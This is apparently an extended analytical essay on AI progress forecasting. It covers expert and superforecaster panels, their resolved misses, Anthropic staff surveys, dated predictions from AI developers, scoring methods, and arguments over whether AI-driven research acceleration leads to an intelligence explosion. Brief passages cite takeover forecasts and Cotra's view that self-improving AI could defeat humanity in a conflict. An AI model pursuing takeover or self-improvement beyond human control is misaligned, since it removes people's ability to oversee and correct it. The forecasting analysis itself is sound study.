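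The share of experts expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another may expect the whole panel to agree and see a 23% chance that it agrees on "rapid". Both answer 23%, but the second takes rapid progress far more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal also explained the error of confusing the two. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger's summary still gave the average expert's answer as a 23% chance. The eighth wave's question about AGI avoids this mistake because a majority vote either happens or doesn't.

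AI forecasters may soon make framing effects easier to study. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Developers can give such a system a snapshot of past information, change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. A researcher could therefore ask the same forecaster the tasks and occupations questions without the first answer affecting the second, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first. The result would show how wording affects the AI, but not necessarily how it affects people.

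### How panels did on questions that have resolved

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast how AI would score by mid-2025 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute averaged the probabilities each group had given to the four outcomes that occurred. The average was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

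Both groups did worst on the Olympiad, where AI reached gold standard in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Forecasting researchers often grade such answers with the Brier score, which for an event that happens is

(1 − probability)²

On a scale where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Both forecasts were bad, although the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

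LEAP's early forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares them with what happened. Todd, a panelist, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most other panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

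| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2035 | Superforecasters, 2022 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold in 2030 | Experts, 2022 | July 2025 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem solved around 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters on LEAP | $100 billion by July 2026 |
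| 4% of work tasks AI-assisted by the end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 5.7% |

The mathematics problem was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic than the AI researchers. The top quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and the bottom quarter gave 30%.

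Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected low benchmark scores to rise by equal amounts, when steady progress tends to multiply them. A model that has just gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%.

Superforecasters may also have been at a disadvantage because their reputation rests largely on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described by Hindustan Times, found that they could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. But 300 days is a small fraction of the time to 2047.

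Superforecasters do seem to have learned from their misses. In 2022 they expected slower progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon, and they had raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts had.

The size of past errors is a poor basis for correcting the 2050 date, because the result depends on which error is used. The superforecasters expected Olympiad gold to take 13 years, and it took three, a little under a quarter as long. If the same ratio held for AGI, the experts' 24-year wait would end around 2032. The AI researchers expected their mathematics problem to take about 29 years, and it took less than two. That ratio would put AGI in 2027.

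The comparison is also unfair to the panels. When people forecast the date of an event, underestimates of progress show up before overestimates. If AI researchers expect some ability in 2042 and it takes until 2070, nobody can count the error until 2042. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date don't have this bias, and they were also too low. But most of the large misses concern mathematics and coding, where AI companies can check answers automatically and train heavily on the results. The panels came closer on how widely people use AI at work, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

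The definition of AGI in LEAP's eighth wave combines ability with cost and performance in every non-physical occupation. A panelist who badly underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath could still be right that AI will take decades to meet that definition in some occupations. The panels' record is a good reason to expect strong AI mathematicians and programmers earlier than they did, but a much weaker reason to move the panel's 2050 date for AGI by any particular number of years. The panel answered months before the Millennium problem was solved and METR published its findings about Anthropic, so its members may no longer hold that view.

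Conditional questions can show where such disagreements lie. In *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI reached certain levels of research ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did, while the superforecasters gave 8%. The figure rose to 18% if AI was assumed to beat human researchers at month-long projects, presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts had started above that. If so, much of the original gap was about whether AI would get that good, rather than what would happen afterwards. But in a group of 10, the median could move a long way if one or two people changed their minds.

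### Nine in ten at Anthropic

Staff at an AI company have private information that panels of outsiders lack. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own employees, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked US adults matching questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September, the public figure was 44%.

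The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the groups should also have disagreed about what AI could already do.

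This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who has watched several internal models arrive in quick succession learns mostly about the rate of improvement, and would use that knowledge in forecasting 2030. In August, Anthropic's staff were already working amid the acceleration that METR reported in November, and most outsiders didn't yet know about it. On this point at least, the staff had good reason to expect faster progress than the public did.

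Anthropic's staff also use AI more than most US workers and do work that suits it better. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030. The figure was 33% among people in computing, engineering and science, 40% among those in these fields who regularly used AI, and 75% among Anthropic's staff. Similar work and regular use account for 12 points of the 47-point gap, or about a quarter. Some of the rest may come from larger budgets for AI tools and early access to unreleased models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* lists among the possible reasons. But Anthropic's surveys of staff productivity showed that people who use AI heavily can also misjudge how much it helps them.

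Selection could easily explain much of the remaining difference. People who think AI will soon stall have little reason to join Anthropic, and staff who come to think so may leave. For each ability in the survey, 19% to 40% of the public said AI would never reach it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Experience at work is unlikely to have persuaded nearly every doubter.

Employees also have a financial interest in believing that their company's product will be enormously valuable, and Anthropic benefits when others believe it. But most of them also expected US unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, which is awkward publicity for the company. Their answers may be sincere and still reflect years of working with colleagues who expect the same future.

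Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was very similar among staff and US workers. The groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, rather than about how it will affect the economy. The survey's figures for economic growth need more caution because the researchers calculated them from other answers. The implied annual US growth rate in 2030 is 17.1% for the median employee and 5.4% for the median adult. Even 5.4% is more than double last year's 2.2%, and many respondents might not have chosen it if asked directly.

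Anthropic could poll employees in their first week, before they have seen anything confidential, to help determine whether staff answer differently from outsiders because of what they know or because of who joins the company. If new employees gave the same answers as longer-serving colleagues, inside knowledge would explain little of the difference. Anthropic could also compare staff who use unreleased models with those who don't, and publish the share of employees who didn't answer the poll.

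One of the survey's forecasts can soon be checked. About 90% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Whoever scores the forecast will have to decide how much human help an AI can receive and still count as working "on its own".

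## Developers' dated predictions compared with independent forecasts

Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their leaders have also published dates for particular milestones. A few of those dates have passed, and the rest fall between early 2027 and the end of 2028, so outsiders can check these predictions long before a panel's median forecast of 2050.

### A forecast, two goals and a personal view

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. The web post announcing them included a forecast in the company's name: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every digital interface a human worker can. They would also work through complex tasks by themselves for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

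The document Anthropic (2025) submitted is more cautious about the date. It says powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which someone could write while thinking it only 20% likely. But it also says, without qualification, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, who examined the forecast for Redwood Research in November 2025, took it to mean about a 50% chance by early 2027 and perhaps 80% by the end of the administration.

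OpenAI's two dates are goals, which chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman also said the company might completely fail to reach the second goal, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong. By June 2026, however, Daily Sabah was reporting that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its successors with little human involvement, by March 2028. In its own post in September, OpenAI still claimed only strong progress towards an automated researcher, so the newspaper probably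 reported a goal as a forecast.

The 60% figure often attributed to Anthropic is the personal view of its co-founder Jack Clark. In the newsletter *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Elsewhere the essay sets an easier condition, requiring only an AI powerful enough that it could plausibly do this. Clark put the chance at 30% for 2027, because AI had not yet shown the creativity that he thinks research sometimes needs. He also said in advance, as few forecasters do, that a miss would mean current methods have some fundamental deficiency that people would have to invent a way around.

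### The deadlines that have passed

In spring 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that the first forecast had not come true, although the details were complicated. Mint reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. That wording suggests the share was still below 90%. If so, Amodei's first forecast was at least eight months too early even for his own company, although he was right to expect a large increase.

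The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research, though. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% in autumn 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI therefore set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result. The definition gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the AI may fail and still qualify.

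According to the same post, people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, whatever their overall success rate. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because the words "under human direction" in the goal allow for help, but an outsider could easily imagine a more independent intern than the one OpenAI has.

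OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and is little guide to how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which is a better clue to the 2028 goal. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would set its own research questions, which is close to the part of the job that OpenAI's researchers have delegated least.

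### Greenblatt's test of the Anthropic date

To test Anthropic's prediction without waiting until 2027, Greenblatt defined powerful AI, worked out what would have to happen earlier for it to arrive on time, and then checked those milestones.

Greenblatt first defined powerful AI as AI that can do virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work of most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be clearly wrong.

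Greenblatt took the steps from the scenario AI 2027, in which AI of roughly this ability arrives in September 2027. The AI of October 2025 seemed to match what the scenario described for June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so every interval had to shrink to about 60% of its length. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives six months before powerful AI. The compressed schedule shortens that gap to about three and a half months, which puts the superhuman coder in December 2026.

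| Date | What the schedule required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8x as fast, and AI completes most one-day tasks | Greenblatt estimated 1.75x in April |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x, and most two-week tasks | At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of 4–8 hour tasks unaided |
| September 2026 | 5x, and most tasks that take many months | Anthropic's staff reported 12x by October; OpenAI claimed tasks of a few days, with direction |
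| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes massive software projects that are easy to check | Greenblatt reported in April that it often could |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | In October AI still mainly assisted Anthropic's staff |

The evidence for June and September is imperfect because it comes partly from OpenAI, while the schedule concerned Anthropic, and because the 12x is a self-report about productivity in general. If staff overstated it fourfold, the true figure was 3x, well short of the required 5x. But the agents need help with a day's work, and no plausible correction to the evidence would show that they can do months of work alone.

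The schedule started from tasks of about 1.5 hours in October 2025. Reaching eight-hour tasks by March required task length to double roughly every two months, and reaching two working weeks by June then required it to double in less than a month. Anthropic's date now looks very unlikely, although Greenblatt's deadline is still seven months away.

A defender of the date could point out that Anthropic never endorsed these steps. Greenblatt also assumed fairly smooth progress, and a sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI after every step had been missed. But Greenblatt estimates that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in AI software engineering happen about once in ten years, which implies about a 6% chance of one in any seven months. The breakthrough would also have to be large enough to produce powerful AI by the date.

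The same checks show that Greenblatt expected too little, so results so far fall between the company's forecast and its critic's. In the 2025 post, Greenblatt predicted that engineers would be working 1.75x as fast by December 2026, but Greenblatt's own estimate reached that figure in April. The post also extended METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and METR's results included a model slightly above that in May. Greenblatt expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion by early May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, reported by Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, is equivalent to $67 billion a year. Greenblatt had also expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, Mowshowitz notes, while METR found 1.9x at Anthropic.

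### Putting forecasts on the same footing

Clark's 60% probability and a panel's 2050 date are forecasts of different events. Four adjustments make a comparison fairer or show that it is impossible.

1. Match the milestones.
2. Match the conditions.
3. Turn each answer into probabilities for the same deadlines.
4. Note when each person gave the answer.

Forecasts can disagree partly because they predict different milestones. Clark's wording covers an AI that trains its own successor by repeating a known recipe more slowly than people would. Greenblatt's standard for automating AI research is harder to meet, because AI must also advance the field at least about as fast as people would.

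Some forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they aren't directly comparable with Clark's 60%, which makes no such assumption. If Clark saw a 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule the milestone out, the 60% would all come from the other 80% of cases, and Clark's forecast assuming no pause would be 60/80, or 75%. Someone who gives 60% assuming no pause, and sees the same 20% chance of one, has an overall forecast of 48%.

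To convert a median into a probability for another date, the simplest rule is to assume the same chance of arrival every month for as long as the milestone has not arrived. If the median is M months away, then

chance within T months = 1 − 0.5^(T/M)

In April 2026, Greenblatt's median date for parity in AI research was early 2031, about 58 months away. The end of 2028 was about 33 months away, so the rule gives a 33% probability of parity by then. This is close to Greenblatt's stated probability of just under 30% for fully automated AI research by the same date.

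This method fits Clark's forecast less well. A constant monthly chance from May 2026 that gave 60% by the end of 2028 would give 44% by the end of 2027, but Clark said 30%. Clark must therefore think that the monthly chance rises. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, Clark's two figures imply a 43% chance that it arrives in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 points). Straight-line interpolation between the two figures puts Clark's median around the end of August 2028. A second probability from the forecaster is therefore more useful than any formula applied to the first.

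The date of a forecast can matter more than who made it. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* shows three of the scenario's authors moving to later dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back toward earlier ones in early 2026. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited Kokotajlo's change of mind in support of his own view, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. A year later Kokotajlo's baseline was an intelligence explosion in 2027, so quoting him without a date can support either side.

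The table includes these adjustments. The figures for Ege Erdil, a researcher whose AI timelines are longer than many colleagues', come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | None stated | About 50% by early 2027 (Greenblatt's reading) | Perhaps 80% (Greenblatt's reading) |
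| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | None stated | Not comparable: a goal | Not comparable: a goal |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | None stated | No figure | Just under 30% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to train its successor alone | None stated | 30% | 60% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | A majority of the panel must agree it exists | Not comparable: at most 20% | Not comparable: at most 20% |
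| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely | Likely |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% | At least 35% to 65% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | None stated | No figure | About 20% |
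| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Not comparable: "material risk" within 6–12 months | Not comparable |

Two pairs of forecasts can be compared fairly directly. In one, Greenblatt and Clark wrote within weeks of each other about similar milestones and the same deadline. Clark gave odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour and Greenblatt about 2.3 to 1 against, so their odds differed by a factor of about 3.5. Clark's milestone was easier, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

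The other pair of forecasts, from Erdil and the AI Futures Project, dates from November 2026, after METR's report, and concerns AI that beats human experts. The project's range starts at 35%, above Erdil's 20%, even though its deadline is a year earlier. The project assumes no slowdown, but that cannot explain much of the gap. The chance of a pause that prevents the milestone would have to be 43% to lower even the 35% figure to 20%.

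LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20% overall, so their chance for 2028 can be no higher than that, but their published answers don't show how much lower it is. Their definition of AGI also adds a cost requirement and a vote. Clark's forecast is hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's because METR published its findings in the six months between them. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in response, which is more than enough to account for the gap between the two forecasts.

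The forecast from Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, concerns an outcome, AI takeover, and has no percentage attached in the phrase Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #194*. A takeover requires AI that is capable enough, that tries to take control and that people fail to stop. Someone could therefore be as confident as Kokotajlo about superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and still think takeover unlikely. It is harder to think takeover plausible without also thinking very capable AI plausible, so Christiano's warning suggests that such AI is a serious possibility within a year, but it gives no probability.

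### Scoring one distant date and ten near ones

The Brier score, which showed how badly panels had forecast the Mathematical Olympiad, also works for events that fail to happen. The score is then the probability squared, and lower is still better. Take Anthropic's forecast as 50% and Greenblatt's as 6%:

| By the deadline | Anthropic at 50% | Greenblatt at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 0.25 | 0.88 |
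| It does not arrive | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Anthropic scores 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives, because its forecast is 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, Greenblatt scores much better, but that outcome is only 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's (94% compared with 50%). A reader who had trusted both equally should then be about 65% confident in Greenblatt's view. If powerful AI does arrive, the evidence is much stronger and favors Anthropic's view by more than eight to one.

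Mowshowitz expects people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that everyone who warned about it was wrong. He thinks forecasters should lose some credibility, but only in proportion to the probability they gave. Events should arrive later than a good forecaster's median about half the time. Greenblatt similarly says that one failed 50% forecast shouldn't change anyone's mind much, but that the people who made it should admit it failed.

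Scoring several forecasts identifies the better forecaster much more reliably than scoring one. Suppose one forecaster gives every milestone on a list a 60% chance, another gives each a 30% chance, and 60% is correct. With one milestone, the first forecaster scores better only 60% of the time. With ten independent milestones, the first scores better whenever at least five occur, which happens 83% of the time. If 30% is correct instead, the second forecaster's chance of scoring better rises from 70% with one milestone to 85% with ten.

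Ten milestones that all depend on the same thing provide little more evidence than one. If engineers' speed, code volume and time horizons all rise because of one new training method, a forecaster who didn't foresee that method will be wrong about all three. A good list would include different kinds of evidence, such as revenue, how long agents work without help, and how well AI chooses experiments. Near dates also let forecasters correct themselves while it still matters. The blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March its forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. Even milestones a few months away need careful wording, because the blog's author also thought that AI had disproved a prediction about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, then found on checking that the result was more ambiguous.

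### Whether the dates are marketing

Both companies stand to gain a lot if people believe their products will soon be immensely powerful. They announced in early June 2026 that they had filed for stock market listings, and Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report. Marcus told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to answer a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

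The date for powerful AI that Anthropic published in March 2025 gives these critics some support. Anthropic published it alongside requests to the government, including tighter export controls on chips, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and faster government purchases of AI. The last two would clearly help Anthropic's business, and all of them seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. Anthropic also stated the date more confidently in its web post, which more people would read, than in its submission.

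Developers' predictions are usually defended on the grounds that staff see evidence outsiders don't, which is a good defence of what staff said in 2026, when they were using models stronger than any the public had. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, and that METR's findings should have surprised nobody who listened. The defence is poor for Anthropic's March 2025 date, which the company published seven months before the acceleration that METR measured. Greenblatt also knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later, so access to the same internal models evidently did not lead most staff to the same date. Nor does the defence apply to Clark's 60%, which he says rests mainly on public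 information.

Commercial motives also don't explain why people with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions. Marcus called AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for the companies, but its authors pushed their dates back in 2025, when keeping the earlier dates would have been better marketing. Mint's article finds Anthropic's leaders apparently sincere, since they have voiced the same worries for years, though it takes the cynical view seriously because any market leader would like its competitors to stop.

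AI companies' interest in impressing investors is a good reason to distrust them when they judge whether they have met their own goals, as OpenAI did with its research intern goal. It is a weaker reason to push every date they predict back by several years, because in 2026 many independent forecasters underestimated progress. The companies could best address this distrust by publishing predictions for the next six months as well as the next three years. Greenblatt asked Anthropic for such short-term predictions in 2025. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have little reason to publish them, because they could so quickly be proved wrong.

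## Why the same evidence alarms some forecasters and not others

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within weeks Daniel Kokotajlo had concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, while Ramez Naam had argued that the charts behind such forecasts badly mislead people about what AI can do. Both knew METR's conclusions. To see where they disagree, it helps to break the argument from faster research to serious concern into five claims:

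1. Measured progress has sped up.
2. AI caused most of the speed-up.
3. The speed-up will feed itself.
4. Benchmark gains carry over to real research.
5. Faster progress will outrun safety work.

When an argument depends on five claims, modest disagreements about each claim can add up to a large disagreement about the whole argument. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, puts 33% on the whole argument. Someone who gives each claim 50% puts 3% on it, and will probably think the first person is too alarmed.

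### One company's scores and everyone else's

Even Naam accepts that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025. METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. The recent trend on the graph is 29 points a year, so by METR's ratio the old pace was about 15, and 1.63 times that is about 25. Over the next year the two readings differ by only four points, and both are at least ten points above the old trend.

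The evidence from other companies is weaker. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster. OpenAI's pretraining loss, however, improved enormously between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, after barely changing in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

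Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, a possibility Benjamin Todd also raised in the spring. A company that is catching up should slow down once it reaches the frontier, so each new strong model from Anthropic makes this explanation less plausible.

### What OpenAI's staff would trade for their agents

In the spring, Todd thought AI's help was too small to explain Mythos Preview (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). He relied on a productivity estimate close to Greenblatt's, and preferred two other explanations, a fluke and an unusually large training run. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October.

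Other inputs may still have contributed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its latest model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company.

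A rough check comes from a poll in which OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Under Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30% less experiment compute does research at 0.7^0.45, or about 85%, of its usual speed. If staff are indifferent between that loss and losing the agents, the agents make research about 1.17 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The corresponding serial labour acceleration is 1.34x.

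The headcount answer gives nearly the same result. A team that would accept shrinking to 60% of its size to keep the agents values them as much as a 1.67-fold increase in staff. The AI Futures Model converts extra workers into faster ones roughly by taking the square root, which here gives 1.3x.

These figures are far below the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported and are consistent with the small rise in OpenAI's index. But respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of working without AI, in which case AI's total contribution is larger. Another OpenAI poll suggests a larger contribution. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

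AI may really be speeding up Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google. If so, someone who generalises from METR's study will be more worried than someone who averages the three companies, although a single company could start an intelligence explosion on its own.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", Mother Jones reports. The calculation is naive in that it assumes the recent acceleration will continue to compound. Cotra takes the possibility seriously because, in Cotra's view, AI systems that emerged from the feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat humanity in a conflict.

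Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development further once it matches people's research taste. OpenAI's staff have seen some progress in this ability. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. These are a few recollections about two models, but they concern the ability on which the AI Futures Project's take-off forecast most depends.

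*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop becomes self-sustaining at a returns parameter (r) of 1, this implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, with computing power held fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would take 16 times as long as the one before, and the loop would fade almost at once. On the AI Futures Model's median settings, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, driven by ever more resources, and acknowledges that he could be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

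Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two things in September that could slow progress: tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' time as AI does the rest, and computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks ease. METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck in the coming year, but its analysis is redacted, so it can do little to persuade someone who already agrees with Naam.

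People have read Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads in opposite ways. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the figures don't imply this. In his view, handing a task to AI is different from automating it, automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and even automating the whole process need not speed up progress.

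Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He adds that researchers who consult similar models may converge on similar ideas.

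These are good reasons not to read the automation percentage as a measure of speed, but weaker reasons to expect only modest acceleration, because the work that only people can do may be a small share of the total. If it takes up 10% of researchers' time, AI could still make them up to ten times as fast.

Dwarkesh Patel came to believe that AI research could speed up suddenly because of AI's success in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

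Pachocki makes the same comparison from inside OpenAI. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when an upgrade to one model suddenly led to a run of major results. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so Pachocki thinks a similar run of results could come in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

Pretraining research resembles mathematics more than critics of mathematical benchmarks usually allow, because it also has a clear measure of success, which is whether a new method lowers the loss. But a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a pretraining idea at full scale takes a great deal. AI could therefore produce promising ideas much faster than the company can test them.

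### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Little direct evidence showed whether benchmark gains carry over to real research until AI companies began publishing records of their agents' work. OpenAI did so in September 2026, Google followed with a similar chart for one period, and OpenAI published a longer series on 18 November. Three days later, Naam compared these records with predictions based on benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

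Naam began with a rule of thumb that links the Epoch index to METR's time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five index points corresponds to a doubling of the task length that AI completes 80% of the time. The rule converts any model's index score into an expected time horizon, which he could compare with the companies' own success rates. He adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

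| Company | 80% horizon on real internal tasks | Benchmark estimate divided by real horizon | Implied benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

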